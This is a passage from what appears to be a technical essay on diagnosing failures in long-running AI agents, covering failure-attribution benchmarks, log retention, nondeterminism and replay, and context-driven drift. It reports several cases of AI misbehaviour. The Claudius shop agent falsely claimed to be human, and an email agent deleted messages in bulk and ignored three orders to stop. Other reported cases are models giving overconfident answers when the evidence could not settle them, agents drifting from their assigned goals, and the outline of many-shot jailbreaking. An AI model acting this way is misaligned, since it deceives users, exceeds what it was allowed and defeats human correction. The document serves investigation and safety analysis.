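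Better models account for part of the improvement. Claude Opus 5 found 46.4% of the decisive steps in the shorter logs by reading each log in a single pass, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o. Organising the log also helps. Bakish and colleagues use one agent to map which steps reused the output of earlier steps, and a second to follow the map backwards from the failure, checking each link against the log. The error-propagation method also traces failures backwards, and it got its results with GPT-4o.

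These logs are still short for a long deployment. A newer collection, LongRCA, has 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selected the steps to examine by following handoffs between agents and repeated content. It beat the most accurate rival method on each benchmark by two or three points while using at least 66% fewer tokens. On a different set of failed runs, *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed the decisive step about half the time. A Vending-Bench run can have 2,000 messages, and nobody seems to have tried any of these methods on logs from a month of running a shop.

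The scores also depend on where the errors usually occur. If the labelled step is usually the last one, a rule that always selects the last step will score well without using the record's contents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore counts a method as an improvement only if it beats the best rule of this kind.

Some of the measured inaccuracy in finding the cause of a failure reflects disagreement about which error counts as the correct answer. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the Who&When definition, the invention is the decisive error, since correcting it would have saved the run. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the decisive error is the failed check, because the run could still have recovered until then. *Diagnosing with Insights*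 (2026) reports that many of GPT-5.1's apparent mistakes on Who&When were later steps in the same chain of errors as the labelled one. *DoVer* (2025) relabelled part of the benchmark and found 14 cases with uncertain answers, some of them because a single log contained several separate attempts at the task. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a set of defensible answers instead of one.

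Some of the difficulty in finding causes also comes from missing evidence, which a better record can fix. Who&When mostly records what the agents wrote and leaves out the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to settle reliably. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs, configurations and tool logs. Their standard method found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with the full records and 17% of the time with outputs alone. Letting it rerun parts of the system raised the 30% to 33%. In this experiment, saving the exact context helped much more than being able to rerun parts of the system.

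Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, looked at which parts of a log make the difference. They built artificial workflows in which one component picks a reference to the wrong record, and nothing visibly goes wrong until several steps later. Four of the five models they tested found the origin at least 84% of the time from full logs. Zhu and Pu then cut the logs down to the generic fields of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. All five models still detected nearly every failure, but none found the origin more than 0.5% of the time. They usually blamed the step where the damage appeared. Removing only the record of which reference had been chosen reduced accuracy to zero. (The design guarantees some of this, since without that field each faulty run has an exact double with a different origin.)

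Such doubles are a good test of honesty about weak evidence, because the right answer is that the origin can't be determined from the log. Even when instructed to say so, GPT-5.5 named a single origin in 87.5% of the harder cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them, and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. An investigator who asks a model to read a log should expect a confident answer whether or not the log supports one.

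Even finding the decisive step would leave much of the Claudius episode unexplained. The first false step that Anthropic reports is the invented conversation with Sarah, and its trigger is unknown. A method with a perfect score on Who&When would identify the right call, but an investigator would still have to look for the trigger, starting with the context of that call.

### What a fuller record costs

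The most useful parts of a log are often the most private, such as customers' messages, the contents of files and sometimes account details. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask. But redaction can remove information that investigators need. When Zhu and Pu blanked out the contents of 218 real failure logs from the collection by Chen and colleagues, step-level accuracy fell to zero, from a range of 9.6% to 24.3% across models. Replacing a customer's name also changes the tokens, so activations computed from the redacted text will not quite match the originals.

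Retention limits are a particular problem for long deployments. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for approved customers. If a false note from the first week causes trouble in the sixth, the record of the call that produced it will already be gone under a 30-day limit. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep records for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigating, and set a longer period from the start for agents that handle money or can access users' accounts. A deployer can also keep its own copy.

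That copy may still lack the model's reasoning, which some providers hide from their customers. The provider may then hold the reasoning while the deployer holds the notes, the files and the scaffold's history, so neither can reconstruct the episode alone. If the deployer saves the provider's identifier for each call, the two can match their records later, unless the provider has deleted its records.

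### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The recorded events must help identify risks and monitor the system. The Act does not require the exact context of every model call to be logged, so a log could comply and still be of little use for finding what triggered a failure.

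After a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate and must report to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of it. Before informing them, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so a company has to check which date applies to its system. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had a separate duty since August 2025 to document and report serious incidents.

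A shop agent that says it is wearing a blazer is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, and the claim is unlikely to count as a serious incident, so the record will contain only what the companies involved chose to keep.

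## Checking the surrounding software and running the episode again

Some sudden changes in behaviour come from faults in the surrounding software and have little to do with what people wrote to the model. The servers may have run the model incorrectly, or the scaffold may have removed part of its context without anyone noticing. It makes sense to check for such faults before theorising about the conversation or running the episode again.

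### Faults in the servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping infrastructure faults.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. Short requests got worse answers there. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

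The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the previous request. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 55% of 100-message sessions would have included at least one bad reply. Stickiness concentrates the bad replies in fewer sessions, with many in each. Someone reading one of those transcripts could easily conclude that the conversation's growing length had caused the decline.

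The next fault began on 25 August with a configuration mistake on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The mistake occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The last fault was in how Anthropic's software found the most probable tokens on TPUs. The software samples Claude's output only from these tokens, which together typically make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability, and it used a fast approximate method to find them. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing and added a workaround. In August 2025, they thought they had found the root cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, so they fixed it and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also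 been hiding a bug in the approximate method, which sometimes gave completely wrong results with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together). Whether the bug appeared also depended on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it reversed the change as a precaution.

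Several things delayed the diagnosis. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

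A customer investigating a single episode can't see any of this, but can check whether other sessions went wrong at the same time. A server fault on 31 March 2025 would probably have disturbed many users of Claude Sonnet 3.7 besides Claudius. Corrupted tokens also seem unlikely to produce a consistent story about a blazer and a signed contract, although one odd token early on could have started the story, since everything the model writes is added to its context.

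### When the scaffold removes part of the context

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code again. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, changes to the scaffold caused the problems this time, and the servers were working properly.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so that the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper and faster to resume. Servers cache their work on recent contexts, and once the cache expires they have to process the whole context again. In an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens, and the next message alone uses a significant part of the user's allowance (InfoQ, 2026).

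The software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce. One of them, a display change, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

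Two other changes made the cause harder to identify. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code had the model reason less by default. From 16 to 20 April, its system prompt included an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests.

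The reasoning bug appeared only after the agent had been idle for an hour. Even a very long test would have missed it if the agent never paused, whereas an agent running a shop is idle for hours every night.

Many scaffolds also remove parts of the context on purpose. In compaction, when the context gets too long, the scaffold has a model summarise the older messages and replaces them with the summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, that instruction no longer affects the agent, however clearly the user gave it.

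This seems to have happened to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, in February 2026. Yue had connected her email to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent running on a Mac mini. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, as Fortune (2026) reported. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction in the process. It started deleting emails in bulk. Within three minutes Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on until she ran to the computer. (*Fortune* wrote that it deleted the entire inbox. One command in Yue's screenshot covered everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep.)

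AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the compaction explanation to Yue, and checking it would require the compaction summary. The explanation fits the difference between the two inboxes, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored three orders to stop, because Yue sent those after the compaction. The scaffold may have held new messages back until the agent finished its series of commands, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. The saved context of the next model call would show whether the messages had reached the model.

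The transcript of a case like this is misleading because it still contains the instruction near the top, so the agent appears to have disobeyed it. An investigator has to check whether the instruction was in the context sent to the model just before the first deletion. If it was missing, the agent did not disobey it.

### Why the same input can give different output

If the software looks sound, the next step is a replay, running the model again from a saved point in the episode. The reply will usually differ from the original, mostly because of random sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness because the software then always picks the most probable token. But outputs still vary, and in 2025 Anthropic warned customers that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at zero.

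The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic, which has no room for fractions in numbers between 1,024 and 2,048:

$$(1230+23.4)+23.4\;\to\;1253+23.4\;\to\;1276$$

$$1230+(23.4+23.4)\;\to\;1230+46.8\;\to\;1277$$

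The order depends on what else the server is doing. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip with two processors that has to add four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, for one request. If the request is alone, the chip splits the work between the processors and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch contains four requests, there is enough work for each processor to take whole requests, so one processor adds all four numbers in sequence, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. The same request can therefore give results that differ in the last digits.

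A model performs a vast number of such sums for each token. The differences usually don't matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks first. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens of output each. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, and after that almost none of their tokens matched position by position.

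The best-known demonstration is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. It traced the differences to the number of other requests in the batch, which varies from run to run. The lab also showed that a common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because nearly all the operations give exactly the same result when repeated on the same batch. It then rewrote three kinds of operation (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical, but a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

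vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging. It also lets the user set a seed for each request, which makes random sampling repeatable. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that is still in beta and lists the models tested with it, all of which have downloadable weights. On a busy server the cost can be much higher. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed reproducible output to ten that did not, the whole server ran at less than half the speed it reached with eleven ordinary requests.

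These modes do not always give identical results either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two setups of each program. They varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, its use of cached work, and whether it read a text in one go or produced it token by token. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four setups gave identical numbers in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four setups had mismatches in every kind of comparison, and the worst matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and producing a text. That comparison is the closest to a replay, because in a replay the server reads in one go what the model originally wrote token by token. Qin and colleagues compared the raw numbers behind the probabilities, so many of the mismatches would not have changed a word. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons. Even so, a replay on different hardware or with a later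 version of the software may differ, and Zhao and colleagues exclude both from the guarantee for their system.

Customers of closed models have less control. OpenAI offers a seed but promises only a "best effort", and it may update the relevant server settings a few times a year. According to OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings. The current list of request options in Anthropic's *Create a Message* includes neither a temperature nor a seed. Providers also withdraw models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to reach its end of life on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after its release, and the list of models no longer includes Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the shop.

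Exact repetition helps a great deal in finding a software bug, but it matters less for most behavioural questions. Someone asking why Claudius claimed to be human wants to know how often that happens from a given context. Rounding changes the probabilities only slightly, so the frequency over many replays should be nearly the same whether or not the server is reproducible.

### Where to restart, and who plays the customers

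The simplest replay restores the context from just before the behaviour and samples only the next output, many times. It needs no tools, websites or people. For Claudius, Anthropic could take the context that led to the claim about Evergreen Terrace, sample 1,000 alternative messages, and count how many describe something only a person could do.

Restarting the episode from an earlier point can show how the situation arose, but the agent will then take actions that need responses. A snapshot can restore its files. For a website or another outside service, the scaffold can return the recorded results as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If the agent makes a different request, there is no recorded result to return. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests having a language model simulate the results of tool calls. A language model could also play the shop's customers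 and the staff of Andon Labs.

The simulation may leave out something that affected the agent's behaviour. A simulated employee may be more patient than the real one who said that there was no Sarah, or the exchange may look so artificial that the model treats it as a test. Investigators can partly check for this by first replaying some uneventful days and seeing whether the agent behaves roughly as it did at the time. They also have to disconnect outgoing tools so that replays of 1 April don't send real emails to Anthropic's security staff.

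### Finding the step where the behaviour became likely

Restarting from several points in turn can show when an episode began to go wrong. Let $c_t$ be the saved context at step $t$, and let $p_t$ be the probability that a run continued from there ends in the behaviour. If $k_t$ of $n$ replays do so, the estimate of $p_t$ is $k_t/n$. The probabilities at neighbouring steps are related:

$$p_t=\mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{t+1}\mid c_t\,\right].$$

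The risk at one step is the average of the risks at the next step, taken over everything that might have happened in between. If the measured risk jumps, what happened was worse than the average alternative. A jump after the model's own message came from random sampling, which could have produced a different message, while a jump after an employee's message came from outside the model.

Suppose the behaviour of interest is Claudius's promise to deliver products in person, and replays gave these (invented) results:

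| Restart point | Runs ending in the promise |
|---|---|
| Before the invented conversation with Sarah | 0.1% |
| After it | 2% |
| After the employee's objection | 20% |
| After the claim about Evergreen Terrace | 95% |

The invention of Sarah multiplied the risk by 20, more than any later step, but the claim about Evergreen Terrace added the most percentage points, 75. The earlier step is the better target for prevention, because stopping the process there would have avoided nearly all the risk, but an alarm might be more useful at the later step, where a warning would almost always be right.

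Testing every step would be wasteful, so an investigator can start with a dozen evenly spaced points and add more where the rate changes. This is safer than repeatedly halving the interval, which would find the right step among 1,000 in about ten rounds if the risk rose only once, but can miss changes if the risk rises and falls several times. Small differences take many runs to detect. With 100 runs per point, an estimate of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points, and an investigator would need about 700 runs at each point to have an 80% chance of telling 10% from 15%.

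Even a sharp jump shows when the risk changed, but not why. The employee's objection might have mattered only because the system prompt had given Claudius a home office, and testing that requires replaying the episode with an altered context.

### The cost of seeing a rare behaviour again

If a behaviour follows from the saved context once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it, by the same arithmetic as for tests before deployment. With a context of 200,000 tokens and one call to the model per replay, that is 600 million input tokens. If the behaviour takes 50 calls to develop, the total is at least 30 billion.

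Caching makes the replays much cheaper, because they all start with the same 200,000 tokens and the server can reuse its work on them. On Anthropic's service the cache lasts five minutes by default, or an hour on request, so the replays should be run close together. Restarting later in the episode saves even more, because fewer replays are needed. If the behaviour follows in 20% of runs from the restart point, 14 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

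### When the behaviour does not come back

Replays that fail to reproduce the behaviour can quickly rule out some explanations. Suppose someone thinks that the saved context made the behaviour occur in 10% of runs. The chance of not seeing the behaviour in 50 replays would then be about 0.5%, so if it never appears, that explanation is probably wrong. If the true rate is one in 1,000, however, the chance of not seeing it is 95%, and investigators would learn almost nothing from its absence. An episode that people investigate because it was so strange may well have been a rare outcome.

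Three thousand replays without a recurrence would suggest that the behavior occurs less than about 0.1% of the time, but only under the conditions of the replay. The saved context may lack reasoning that the model had at the time, the provider may have changed the model or its settings, and the simulated customers may have been more polite than the real ones. If a server fault caused the episode, replays on repaired servers will not reproduce it. Anthropic struggled to reproduce the Claude Code bug while customers were still encountering it, because its setup differed from theirs.

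An investigator with access to the model's probabilities can instead check the original reply with one pass through the text, rather than thousands. The investigator runs the saved context and the reply through the model together and reads off the probability of each token in the reply. If the software was supposed to sample only from the top 99.9% of the probability, and the reply includes a token far outside that range, either the server was faulty or the saved context is not what the model read. If every token falls within the range, the reply was at least possible for a model working normally, however odd it looks. This check would catch a stray Thai greeting but could easily miss a fault like the misrouted requests, which made the answers worse while leaving them plausible.

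A successful replay is more informative. If the behaviour returns at a measurable rate, the saved context and the present software are enough to produce it, and no past server fault is needed to explain it. Investigators still have to compare that rate with the rate from ordinary contexts. If Claude Sonnet 3.7 claimed to have signed contracts in person just as often on a quiet day in the shop, the events of 31 March would not explain the claim.

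## Possible cause: the conversation itself shifts what the model does

If replays show that a behaviour becomes more likely as the saved conversation goes on, the cause may be the conversation as a whole rather than a software fault or any single message. Language models adapt to whatever is in their context, which is a large part of why they are useful.

If a context lists English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with an English word, the model will probably write the French for that word, although nobody has told it to translate and its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Recognising the kind of document helps the model predict the next line, and a few lines of a vocabulary list are usually enough for that. With dozens or hundreds of examples (many-shot learning), a model can even adopt behaviour that its developers trained it to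 avoid. In many-shot jailbreaking, attackers exploit this by filling the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adding a harmful question of their own.

The context of an agent that has worked for weeks is also full of examples. The model predicts its next message from them, even though nobody chose them as lessons.

### Context as evidence

A common explanation treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On this view, the model has learned many patterns that could underlie a text, and the context shifts weight towards the patterns that fit it. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) traces this explanation to work by Xie and colleagues in 2022. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a formula for how behaviour changes with the number of examples,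 and calls the weight on a pattern the model's belief in it.

Let $c$ be an unusual behaviour, such as answering like a narcissist, and $c'$ the model's normal behaviour. For a context $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of $c$ against $c'$:

$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}\times\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before any examples. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better $c$ accounts for the context than $c'$ does. The log posterior odds are therefore the log prior odds plus the log of the evidence.

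If every example counted equally, the log evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. In practice, models respond less and less to each further example. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the $n$th example adds $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because earlier experiments had found that prediction errors shrink in this way as examples accumulate. The total is approximately

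$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\approx\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Writing $b$ for the log prior odds and converting the odds back to a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, gives

$$P(\text{behaviour})=\sigma\!\left(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right).$$

The power of $N$ comes from measurements of real models. Bayes' rule alone would give the hundredth independent example as much weight as the first.

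Here is an invented example with $b=-6$, $\gamma=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so that the log odds are $-6+0.6\sqrt{N}$:

| Examples in context | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4.8 | 1% |
| 25 | −3 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 225 | 3 | 95% |

Later examples add less to the log odds than earlier ones. The first adds 0.6 and the hundredth adds only 0.03. The probability still stays low for a long time and then climbs, because the sigmoid that converts log odds to probability is nearly flat far from zero and steep near it. A test that stopped at ten examples and sampled 20 replies there would have about a 72% chance of finding nothing unusual.

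The probability never rises by as much as one percentage point per example, so the change is abrupt only in relative terms. But a person reading the transcript sees only the replies, and each reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The model therefore seems normal for dozens of messages and then seems to change.

The behaviour becomes more likely than not at the crossover point,

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

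which is $10^2=100$ in the example. It depends strongly on the prior. If something in the system prompt raised the log prior odds from −6 to −3, the first reply would still be normal 95% of the time, but the crossover would come after 25 examples instead of 100. A home office in Claudius's instructions could therefore have mattered weeks later while making little visible difference on the first day.

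### Tests on yes-or-no questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. Each question gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. Five sets of 1,000 questions covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The context contained up to 128 earlier questions answered in character, and the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer a new one in character. "Yes" was in character for only half the questions, so a model could not score well by always agreeing.

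They also varied the prior by steering the model, which means adding to its activations a vector that points from normal answers towards in-character ones. In the formula, steering with strength $m$ adds $am$ to the log odds. For each model and persona, they fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts.

The formula then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the crossover point, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97. The formula also worked for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. A more capable model may therefore change sooner.

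These correlations are impressive, but the data used for fitting already covered every context length up to 128 examples, at other steering strengths. A tester has the harder problem of predicting behavior in long contexts from results in short ones. In the invented example, even a tester who knew the probabilities at zero and 25 examples exactly could fit both with an exponent $1-\alpha$ of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, which would put the crossover at 141, 100 or 79 examples respectively. At four examples, the three curves give probabilities between 0.7% and 1.0%, and telling them apart would take thousands of sampled replies.

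The formula also describes averages over 100 contexts better than any single context, and an investigator usually has only one context to explain. Accurate predictions of these averages do not show that a model performs Bayesian inference. *Learning Source Structure* cites experiments in which models followed the Bayesian rule closely on the kinds of problems they had trained on but departed from it on others.

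### When the model's own outputs become evidence

In those tests, the researchers supplied every example, and all were in character. An agent, however, writes many of the messages in its own context, and most of them are normal. Bigelow and colleagues' formula counts a normal answer as evidence against the unusual behaviour. If a model's own replies count in the same way, most of them reinforce the normal behaviour below the crossover and the unusual behaviour above it. The effect of an occasional slip would then fade, but outside input that carried the model past the crossover could start a change that continued after the input stopped. Nobody has tested this extension of the formula directly, but there is good evidence that models condition on their own mistakes.

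Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a very simple job. The context contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. The accuracy of individual turns also fell over time. (A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so old errors did not count twice.)

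To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, even though the length stayed the same. Using a larger model did not prevent this decline. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier history helped.

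Reasoning before each answer helped most. Qwen3 models trained to do this were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that each turn was more independent because the scaffold removed the earlier reasoning. Adding numbers is very different from running a shop, and a model can always recalculate the one correct total. It is harder to work out from scratch whether someone called Sarah works at Andon Labs.

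Some repetition may be simple copying, without the model inferring what kind of agent is writing. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied what happens after a scaffold records a failed tool call and its error message. In six small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, the probability of choosing the same failed call from four options rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, 83% of the rise remained, so that share came from having the text of the call in the context. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. *DeLoop* (2026) reports similar repetition in the larger Qwen3-8B, which proposed a call it had already made in about 70% of coding tasks, even when the software blocked repeats.

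Newer models seem to respond to what the history means as well as to its wording. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The models got 66% of the next few entries right after a truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%. Both edited histories showed the right value, so copying alone would have helped in both. Accuracy probably fell because the false history made the entry look finished, although the note also differed from the rewritten entry in its position and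 apparent author.

Deleting every trace of a mistake from the conversation is therefore a poor way to break a feedback loop unless someone also repairs what the mistake changed in the agent's files or accounts.

### Shifts in opinions and goals

The behaviour that changes need not be a mistake. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma, or of whether to answer a potentially unsafe request, for ten rounds. In the reading task, models read political books and other texts of up to 80,000 words. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied an opinion. The table shows how often the answer or choice changed:

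| Model | Answer, after debate | Tool choice, after debate | Answer, after reading | Tool choice, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

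GPT-5 switched sides in 54.7% of its answers, and its agreement moved an average of 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Some answers would have switched without any debate, because replies are sampled, and the researchers picked unsafe requests on which the two models already disagreed. Changing an opinion after a good argument is not a malfunction, but it becomes a problem when users expect the model to hold the view it had last week and nobody has checked whether it still does.

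Claude Sonnet 4's tool choices changed more often than its stated answers, so asking an agent for its opinion is a weak check on what it will do. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude, their stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while their tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on.

In the reading experiment, Geng and colleagues also tested whether models changed their answers because of specific facts in a text or because of its general character. For each political question, they blanked out the sentences most closely related to it. On a selected set of questions, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, with or without the 200 most relevant sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7% when those sentences were blanked out. The Grok result is consistent with the idea that a model uses a long text as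 evidence about which kind of writer or viewpoint to continue. But a book has thousands of sentences, and the remaining ones may have contained much of the argument.

For an agent, a shift in goals matters more than a shift in opinions. *Inherited Goal Drift*, by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), tests agents that run a simulated investment fund. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, but emails and news reports press it to buy stocks in low-emission companies instead. The drift score runs from 0, when all the money is in stocks that fit the goal, to 1, when none of it is. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at or near 0.

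The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after step 30, with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift before, continued GPT-4o-mini's drift and usually increased it. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

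A model's own history can have the same effect. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude switched to the new goal.

Part of the measured drift is a failure to undo earlier decisions. In one set of runs, models put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The effect also varied with the task. When Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover in a simulated emergency room, where agents only had to order a queue of patients, every model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. Still, a company that swaps in a new model halfway through a long deployment cannot assume the model will behave as it did in testing.

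### Evidence that drift can level off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that models usually don't keep moving further from their instructions as a conversation gets longer. They had small open models rewrite a passage under fixed rules (three bullet points, a formal tone and a word limit) while requests to break the rules grew stronger. They also had models play customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn they measured how far the model's token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. The difference fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average difference by 6% to 12%.

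Dongre and colleagues also looked for a force that pulls a model back after it has drifted. If $D_t$ is the difference at turn $t$, they fitted

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

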